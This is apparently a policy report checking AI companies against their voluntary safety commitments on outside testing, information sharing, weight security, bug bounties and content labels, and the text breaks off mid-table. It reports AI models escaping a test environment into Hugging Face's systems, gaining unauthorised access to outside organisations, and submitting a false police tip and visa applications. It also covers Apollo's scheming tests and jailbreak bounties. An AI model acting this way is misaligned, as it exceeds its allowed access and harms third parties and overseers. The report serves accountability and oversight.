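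No single minimum time suits every test, because an automated test may finish in hours, while a trial with human participants or an open-ended search for unexpected behaviour can take weeks. The assessor should check when testers got access and when the model was released. A company that fixed the release date first and gave testers whatever time was left complied only nominally.

The version tested matters because a model keeps changing during training. Developers save copies called checkpoints, and a test on an early checkpoint can miss abilities or faults that the model acquires later. Testing only the finished model can be too late. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a company's staff may use a model internally long before its release, so some of the most severe risks could arise before a final test begins. Apollo,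 which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also says that late tests are limited by a model's awareness that it is being evaluated.

Testers should also have a version of the model without safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still have dangerous knowledge that a jailbreak would expose. The Future of Life Institute credited OpenAI with assessing its models before adding safeguards, and advised Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safeguards. If a model card doesn't identify the version tested, readers can't tell whether the results apply to the released version.

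The hardest thing to establish is whether the test results could have changed the release. Useful evidence includes a risk threshold that the company set beforehand, results that predate the decision, and a named person or committee with the power to delay. The White House text requires none of these, but in Seoul commitment IV the signatories promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their thresholds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outside evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. OpenAI reportedly planned a GPT-4o launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, which counts as evidence against the company on this point.

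### The checklist applied to OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI and xAI are near opposite ends of the range. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment because it ran broader tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. xAI received a failing overall grade and did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

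The OpenAI answers below come from two releases, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The xAI answers cover its flagship model before Grok 4 and include later evidence where available.

| Question | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks? | Outside tests of GPT-5 included laboratory planning, offensive cyber, long autonomous tasks and deception. **Substantive** for these areas | No substantive tests for large-scale risks reported by mid-2025. **No compliance shown** |
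| Who tested? | For o3, the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. **Substantive** | An agreement from May 2026 allows US government tests. **Nominal** unless tests follow |
| For how long? | Less than a week for some o3 testers, according to the Financial Times. **Nominal** for those testers | **No compliance shown** |
| On which version? | Early checkpoints and final launch candidates of o3. **Substantive** | **No compliance shown** |
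| Could it change the release? | OpenAI describes outside tests as a supplement to its own. **Unclear** | **No compliance shown** |

OpenAI named its o3 testers, and the versions they received, in its reply to the survey published in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes the GPT-5 tests, which only partly cover the five areas on the White House list. The tests of laboratory planning and offensive cyber capabilities match two areas. Another area is whether a model can copy itself, which a test of how long it can work alone does not show. OpenAI's examples of outside tests do not include bias, although its own staff could test for that.

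Outside testers now also test for risks that the 2023 text did not name. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, sabotage and "in-context scheming", in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own, for the system card published on 9 July 2026. According to Apollo's *Scheming research*, it compared the model with pre-release checkpoints and recent OpenAI models. This is good evidence of who tested a 2026 release and which versions they tested. A full score for GPT-5.6 would need the other answers to come from the same release, because the time a company gives testers can vary from months to days between models.

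xAI's row of blanks needs some care. It signed only the Seoul commitments, so a missing bias test would not count against it. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for risk assessment in July 2025 and urged it to publish its evaluations in future model cards, but the panel had finished scoring before it could consider Grok 4. The failing grade a year later covers much more than testing. It gives no reason to think that xAI had caught up, but an assessor would have to score each newer model on its own card.

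### Less time for testing

Most of the public evidence that companies have shortened their tests concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that the company was giving staff and outside groups days to test its models, when it had previously allowed months. A person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months with it and discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

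OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It responded to criticism that it often tested checkpoints instead of the finished model by saying that the checkpoints were basically identical to what it released.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but its report fits the Washington Post's earlier account of OpenAI fitting its GPT-4o tests into a week. Automation can shorten a test without making it worse. But automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester's account suggests that finding unforeseen problems takes time. On this evidence, OpenAI has explained why its tests became shorter but has not shown that the shorter tests find as much.

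### Tests by governments

The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which gives the public an overview of two years of results. Readers can't determine from trends across many models whether the institute had enough time to test a particular model, or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work. On 5 May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for evaluations before deployment, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to similar partnerships in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying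 these were continuing on updated terms.

CAISI may test models before and after release. Developers may also give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These terms are good for finding out what a model can do. However, an agreement only allows the government to test a company's models, so an assessor still needs to know which ones it tested and when.

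### METR at Anthropic

Independent evaluators got much deeper access in 2026. From 16 February to 16 March, METR ran a pilot on the risk that AI agents used inside companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning those models write before they answer, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

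METR had also reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, relying mostly on documents. It saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Later in the year, METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access", while its other evaluators received less access and narrower rights to publish.

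EconoTimes reported that the team had six members, with company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it also decides what falls into those categories.

The first results appeared on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. It estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

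Readers cannot check most of the evidence behind that conclusion. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

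METR also described Anthropic's redaction right more broadly than EconoTimes did, saying it covered any non-public information in the report. The assessment began two months before Anthropic's October announcement, which may explain the difference. Under either description, Anthropic could redact evidence but could not change METR's conclusion.

METR disagreed with part of Anthropic's risk assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

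This work is limited evidence that Anthropic kept the red-teaming promise, though. It dealt mainly with how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, rather than testing a new model for all the risks on the White House list. METR also published its review in November, too late to affect any decision Anthropic had made about the July models.

Another of Anthropic's evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, may not be fully independent. Anthropic chose Accenture to red-team its models and test their safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly,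 though it said that pooled or government funding would be better and that neither yet exists.

Accenture is large enough to survive losing the contract, but it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Its findings would be more convincing if it could publish unfavourable ones under the same conditions as METR.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. All four may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The groups have different tasks, and some have additional restrictions.

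| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is provisional |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
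| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience; Goodfire will also publish findings |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well. Alignment tests check a model for behaviour its developers did not intend, such as deception.

Apollo Research will work with "scoped rules of access", according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

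Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of an agreement. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to give them any access beyond what the two agreed. Transluce takes no payment, has editorial control over its report, and will disclose which requests OpenAI declined. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people who oversee the company will see evidence that the public does not.

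The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for testing before release. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but it can publish results only on models that OpenAI has already released. If it found a serious problem in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public, so the public couldn't know whether OpenAI had acted on the warning.

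On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of that pledge. Transluce calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI presents the agreements as meeting a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged in 2026 to work with independent outside evaluators. Mowshowitz considers that plausible.

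Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments promised employee-level access, so giving testers less doesn't breach them. OpenAI's agreements with Transluce and Apollo do offer much more than a few days with a finished model. But Transluce's six weeks don't begin until December 2026 and Apollo's assessment will run into 2027, so neither yet shows how OpenAI responds to an unwelcome result.

### Signatories with little outside scrutiny

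Most of this evidence comes from a few companies. Of the 26 signatories, five have announced agreements with CAISI, and four took part in METR's pilot. Six companies did at least one of these: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, Cohere, IBM and Nvidia did neither, and the Future of Life Institute did not grade them in its 2025 index.

These four companies may still have tested their models privately or hired evaluators under other arrangements. An assessor would have to start from their 2024 scores and then apply the five questions to each newer model card. For Cohere, IBM and Nvidia, which signed the weaker September 2023 text, the assessor should also check whether an omitted risk was relevant to the model.

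Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments, objects to this kind of assessment. It did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey and received a failing grade. It told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly. It said that customers of these companies can add the safety controls they need and that outsiders can examine the models independently.

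Testing before release matters at least as much for Mistral as for companies that keep their weights private, because Mistral cannot take the weights back from anyone who has downloaded them. Outsiders can test an open model more freely than one they reach only through a company's website, but they usually get it on the day of release, so their scrutiny cannot replace earlier testing.

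## Sharing safety information with governments and other companies

When a company finds a danger in its own model, other developers often need to know, because a jailbreak that works on one model may work on theirs. Governments may need time to prepare for what the model can do. The companies agreed in White House commitment 2 to work toward sharing this kind of information with each other and with governments. The scope clauses that limit the red-teaming promise do not apply here, so the commitment also covers models less capable than the leading ones.

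The promise combines four things, and a company can do some of them without the others:

- join a forum on AI safety
- share information about risks inside that forum
- tell other companies something it has not told the public
- tell a government something it has not told the public

The 2024 audit had an indicator for each, and far more companies earned the first point than the last.

### Why membership proves little

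All sixteen companies earned the point for forum membership by joining the government-backed US AI Safety Institute Consortium. Joining fits the wording of the promise, but a company can send staff to meetings about standards without revealing anything about its own models, so its compliance is only nominal until it shares information.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum is better evidence, because its founders asked it to set up channels for sharing information about risks. But the Forum's members did not sign an agreement to share such information until March 2025, twenty months after the first White House signatures. This was too late for the audit, which had given them credit for membership alone.

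### What companies tell each other

Before that agreement, the Forum had notified researchers at member companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's threat reports, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. This probably helped the right people notice the findings sooner, but the information was already public.

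The 2025 agreement covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt their training data
- threats from people trying to break into models or manipulate them
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks

Only the Frontier Model Forum's six members can take part in its information sharing. They may use what they learn only for safety and security, in nine ways that include improving safeguards and designing evaluations, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). This restriction should make companies more willing to reveal a weakness to a competitor. The sharing doesn't cover bias or most other societal risks.

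The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, states that members had shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It doesn't give the number of reports exchanged, their dates, or the companies that sent them, so outsiders can't tell which members sent warnings and which only received them. The full agreement isn't public either, as a commenter pointed out in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check whether or how the Forum enforces it.

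The Forum also said in February that it planned to try sharing information with other frontier developers. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), still listed the same six members in testimony to US legislators that June.

The evidence is better for a few particular exchanges. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that in 2025 OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than Anthropic's own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated misuse. The companies named the models and published results that were sometimes unfavorable to them. This was substantive compliance by both companies, though a single exercise doesn't establish a regular practice.

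The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. The companies had an obvious commercial reason to cooperate. The exchange shows that competitors can share sensitive methods quickly when it benefits them, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would share a finding that embarrassed one of them.

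A public disclosure can also prompt other companies to check for similar problems, as a private warning might. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, this disclosure led the company to search its own records. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and it encouraged other developers to run similar searches.

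OpenAI's disclosure had the effect the White House commitment was meant to have. But it is not evidence that the Forum's private channel works, because Anthropic said the public announcement prompted its search.

### What governments receive

The US government has a formal channel to five companies through their testing agreements with CAISI. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024 and that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Google and Microsoft did not sign until May 2026, almost three years after making the White House commitments.

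These agreements let the government learn about a model by testing it instead of relying on what the company chooses to report. By May 2026, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. That is good evidence that the agreements are being used. But the total covers all developers, so it doesn't show how much each one provided, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had only just joined.

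Information from government tests can also reach the public. The UK AI Security Institute published a report on an incident during its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) mentioned the report and said that the company planned to assess the records of those tests too. In this case, outsiders know which model Anthropic gave the institute and that the tests found something.

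Ten of the sixteen White House signatories are not Forum members and have no agreement with CAISI: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They may share information in other ways, and those that mainly build on other companies' models may have less to share. But their membership of the consortium is not enough evidence that they share risk information, and without more, the finding on that commitment is "no compliance shown".

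### The cryptography findings

The clearest case of a company volunteering dangerous information to a government came in late 2026. While testing unreleased models, OpenAI and Anthropic had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, they said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

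Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, confirmed the main point on 2 December. They announced that "American SI companies have disclosed discoveries" affecting some cryptography in use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. Outsiders therefore have confirmation from both the senders and the recipient, which the Forum does not offer for any of its exchanges.

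The confirmation is not fully independent, because the companies and the government agreed on what to make public. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes them coordinating to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings. The National Security Agency had called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while the three agencies together saw no immediate and widespread threat.

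Outsiders also cannot check whether the companies acted "promptly". The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said only that they had found the weaknesses "in recent months". They did not say whether they had warned other companies before the government's announcement, although the Forum's agreement covers offensive cyber capabilities.

Their caution seems reasonable, since Anthropic openly published less dangerous findings in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic took its more dangerous findings to the government first. Both companies have substantively complied with the commitment to tell governments, but nobody outside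 can verify how quickly they did so.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic was much slower to report a smaller problem. On 18 July 2026, it had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

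Anthropic's public account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), followed on 9 October. The company described several kinds of unintended behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites, and said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It said it had briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

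The police agreed that the tip had done little damage. They found it marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody had forwarded it to them. But they said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They also complained that Anthropic had not told them about the tip for months, according to *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026).

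The two accounts are compatible, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the company told the White House it had discovered the incidents in late September. Anthropic then took roughly one to two weeks to contact the police. The table compares this case with two others in which Claude acted on real systems.

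| What Claude did | When | Anthropic found it | Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's system | January 2026 | August | By 9 September |
| Submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October |
| Sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |

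In all three cases except perhaps the August visa applications, Anthropic took longer to notice the problem than to report it. Slow detection is a weak excuse, because the police had no way to tell that a spam entry came from an AI model, so only Anthropic could have reported it. Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 records missed the January case because the company overlooked the set that contained it. It found that set while gathering material for METR, then widened its search to about 481 million records.

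It is hard to call the late notice a breach of commitment 2, which sets no deadline and covers dangerous capabilities and attempts to circumvent safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes ongoing sharing of this kind from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a particular event. The White House companies promised ongoing sharing more clearly than incident reporting. The false tip is better evidence about whether a company can recognize what it should share.

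The US government has since made its expectations clearer. After Anthropic's disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, told all AI companies to report incidents immediately and said this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that it had not specified any penalties.

### What companies could disclose safely

Companies can fairly reply that they cannot publicly prove what they shared in confidence. Wang and colleagues accept that a company may lack the authority to disclose what it has told a government or another company. Publishing the information could also do harm, since a detailed account of a jailbreak would help people use it. The Forum adds that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

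These are good reasons to keep the content secret, but they do not justify saying nothing about the exchange. A company could usually disclose:

- the date it made a report, and how long after the discovery
- the government body or group of companies that received it
- the broad category, such as a jailbreak or a cyber capability
- whether the recipient confirmed receiving it

For example, a company could say that it reported a jailbreak to the other Forum members six days after finding it, without describing the jailbreak. The cryptography case shows that companies can safely name the recipient and the category even when the subject is extremely sensitive. If exact dates might help an attacker infer how quickly a model found a weakness, the company could give an approximate interval or wait until the danger had passed. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to safer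 cryptography in the first half of 2027, though others may take longer.

If each company's reports were counted, a company could raise its total by passing on trivial findings, and the Forum already warns that too much low-value information can burden recipients. The Forum could instead publish yearly totals for each of its three categories and list the members that had contributed at least one report the others found useful. This would show which members share useful information without revealing any vulnerabilities.

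## Protecting model weights, rewarding flaw reports and labelling AI content

Commitments 3, 4 and 5 in the White House text call for different kinds of evidence. Anyone can test a company's labels by making an AI image and posting it online. Flaw reporting is almost as easy to check, since a company has to publish the rules of a bounty programme to attract reports. But hardly anyone outside a company can see how well it protects its model weights, and a full description of the defences would help someone trying to steal them.

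### How secure is secure enough

Under Commitment 3, companies should limit access to unreleased model weights and keep them in a secure environment, meaning servers and networks that make the weights hard to copy. They should also run an insider-threat programme to look for signs that people with legitimate access are misusing it, such as unusually large file transfers.

The text doesn't specify which attackers these protections have to stop. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and then proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to a stronger class of attacker and includes the measures of the levels below it.

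| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Some measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access logs, multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | Most professionals looking for an easy target | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Insider-threat programme, interfaces that make the weights hard to copy |
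| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND presents these measures as a starting point, not a pass-or-fail standard. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some experts insisted that no more than a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

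Commitment 3 explicitly mentions an insider-threat programme, which RAND's scale first lists at SL3. RAND warns that SL2 does not cover insiders, although they are among the biggest risks at that level. A company that has only reached SL2 has therefore probably not kept the whole promise.

Difficulty is also a weak excuse for lacking an insider-threat programme. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scale to the research methods behind AI models, which commitment 3 does not mention. They concluded that frontier developers can probably begin level 3 measures now, including insider-threat programmes, but may need government help to reach levels 4 and 5.

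### What companies disclosed and conceded

By the end of 2024, Anthropic was the only White House signatory to have disclosed an insider-risk programme, according to Wang and colleagues. OpenAI and Microsoft had described secure research environments with access controls.

Anthropic has since published much more. In May 2025, it described new protections against thieves who don't work for a state. By February 2026, it was listing ten controls in a risk report. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Because a large model's weights take up terabytes, this limit would slow down a thief copying them and make the theft easier to notice. Another requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights. Staff devices can run only approved software, and people with privileged accounts must log in again every hour.

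In the same report, Anthropic concedes two large gaps. It does not claim to stop states that use previously unknown software flaws, or "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These insiders are the people best placed to steal the weights. The two-person rule may stop some of them, but Anthropic says it does not meet the part of SL3 that deals with insiders.

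Anthropic's next risk report, in August, still excluded both groups. In it, Anthropic stated that no frontier developer could currently stop such attackers, according to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also expected the problem to get harder, because developers are spreading their models over more data centres with uneven security, and because stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways to copy a model.

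Outside estimates of the industry are slightly more favorable. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies broadly at SL3. In a talk titled *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and said that no company states its level publicly. Both estimates are informed guesses that no published audit supports.

Companies do use RAND's levels to describe what they think the industry needs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to this on its own, because the overall risk also depends on its competitors. Google DeepMind recommends security levels "generally aligned" with RAND's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls that phrase vague,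 and Google says it follows RAND's goals and principles, not its lists of measures. An outsider therefore can't use those lists to check whether Google has reached a level.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic offers its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so its ability to keep its promise depends partly on how well these three other signatories keep theirs. The paper doesn't show that anyone has exploited this weakness.

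The easiest way for a company to comply in name only is to answer a question about model weights with general facts about security. In December 2024, the Brennan Center asked signatories what they had done to meet the commitments. Ellen Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon the next month, described encryption of customers' data, private network connections and a certificate for managing AI risks. These measures may be good practice, but she did not mention Amazon's own model weights. Google came closer, saying that it trained and stored its models on its own infrastructure with the support of central security teams, but did not say who could access the weights or whether it had an insider-threat programme.

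An incident in April 2026 shows why detection matters. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and that Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip.

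Nobody took any weights, so the incident did not break commitment 3, and Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the contractors had some legitimate access, and an outsider noticed the misuse before the company did. That is a poor sign for Anthropic's ability to catch misuse by insiders, even though the contractors worked on an outside platform and not in its core systems.

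### Published weights, no weights and secrecy

The promise covers only unreleased weights. RAND notes that securing copies of a model has no value once its developer has made it public. A company that plans to publish its weights still has to protect them until release, because its final tests may show that it should not release the model. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reported these leaks at Meta in March 2023 and Mistral in January 2024, and both companies are known for publishing weights. Meta's policy of openness therefore only partly excuses its zero in the 2024 audit.

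For a company such as Palantir, which builds no frontier models, the right finding is "not applicable". Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state which part of the AI supply chain each promise covers. This would avoid judging companies on promises that don't apply to them.

The need for secrecy is the better defence for companies that do have weights to protect, and RAND's measures for SL4 include designating which details of a weight security system are sensitive. Anthropic has become more guarded. Its February list of ten controls marks a redaction at one of them. By August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which, so readers don't know where most of the controls fall short.

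A company could safely publish which kinds of attacker it believes it can stop, whether it has an insider-threat programme, and whether anyone independent has tested its defences. None of this would reveal how to steal the weights. For more sensitive evidence, IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that developers send indicators of insider threats confidentially to regulators. The public still wouldn't see the details, but it would no longer have to rely only on the company's word.

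### Which flaws companies pay for

The main test under commitment 4 is whether a bounty covers the model's behaviour as well as the software around it. A traditional bounty programme covers ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that lets one user read another's chats, but it may not pay for the discovery of a prompt that makes the model explain how to produce a nerve agent.

Anthropic does pay for reports of some flaws of this second kind. It offers "substantial rewards" for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a model's safeguards across a wide range of requests. It also plans to improve its own red-teaming until its staff are better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the bounty participants combined.

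This is substantive compliance for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but it is narrower than the White House wording, which refers to unsafe behaviour in general. A bounty for universal jailbreaks would not reward someone who found that a model deceived its users or gave dangerous advice in answer to one particular question.

The evidence for the other large developers is weaker. Amazon told the Brennan Center that it encourages "reputable researchers" to report security vulnerabilities, including in its AI technologies, but did not say whether a dangerous answer from a model counts as a vulnerability. Google said it was expanding its reward programmes to cover more of its AI systems. The expansion helps only if the new rules accept reports of jailbreaks, which the Google, Microsoft and Meta programmes all still excluded in mid-2024.

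That evidence is now more than two years old, and a company can change its rules at any time. For each programme, an assessor should save a dated copy of the rules and record whether jailbreaks and other unsafe behaviour qualify, how much the company pays, and what it does with valid reports.

Researchers also need legal protection, because probing a model for dangerous behaviour can look like an attack on it. A company can offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Longpre and others that found companies' protections unclear and uneven, and argued that their policies suppressed reports. In its January 2025 reply, Google said it was working "towards consistent, researcher-friendly safe harbor policies". This implies that it did not yet have such policies eighteen months after promising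 to encourage outside reports.

In the contractor incident, someone outside Anthropic reported a problem the company had missed for weeks, and the company fixed it the same day. Commitment 4 was meant to lead to fixes like this, whether or not this report came through a bounty programme.

### Two ways to mark AI content

Commitment 5 lets companies use watermarks, records of a file's origin, or both. A watermark is a pattern embedded in the image or sound that people do not notice but a detector can find. Google calls its version SynthID. OpenAI adopted SynthID in 2026, while Meta uses its own Content Seal, according to the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters (EBU, 2026).

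The other method attaches a signed record to the file. Most large companies use Content Credentials, a standard overseen by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The record can name the AI system that made an image, and its digital signature shows whether anyone has altered it.

Both kinds of mark can disappear. The signature reveals changes to the record but doesn't stop anyone from removing the record. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the information that many platforms rely on. A watermark is harder to lose by accident because it is part of the picture, but heavy compression or editing can damage it. The EBU also saw Google's detector miss an AI image after someone photographed it on a screen.

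### Labels that users never see

Three tests have tracked AI images and videos posted on social media. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran the first over three weeks in 2025. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tracked one clip made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The most recent, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used content from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools.

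| Test | What the testers posted | What users were told |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts labelled (33%) |
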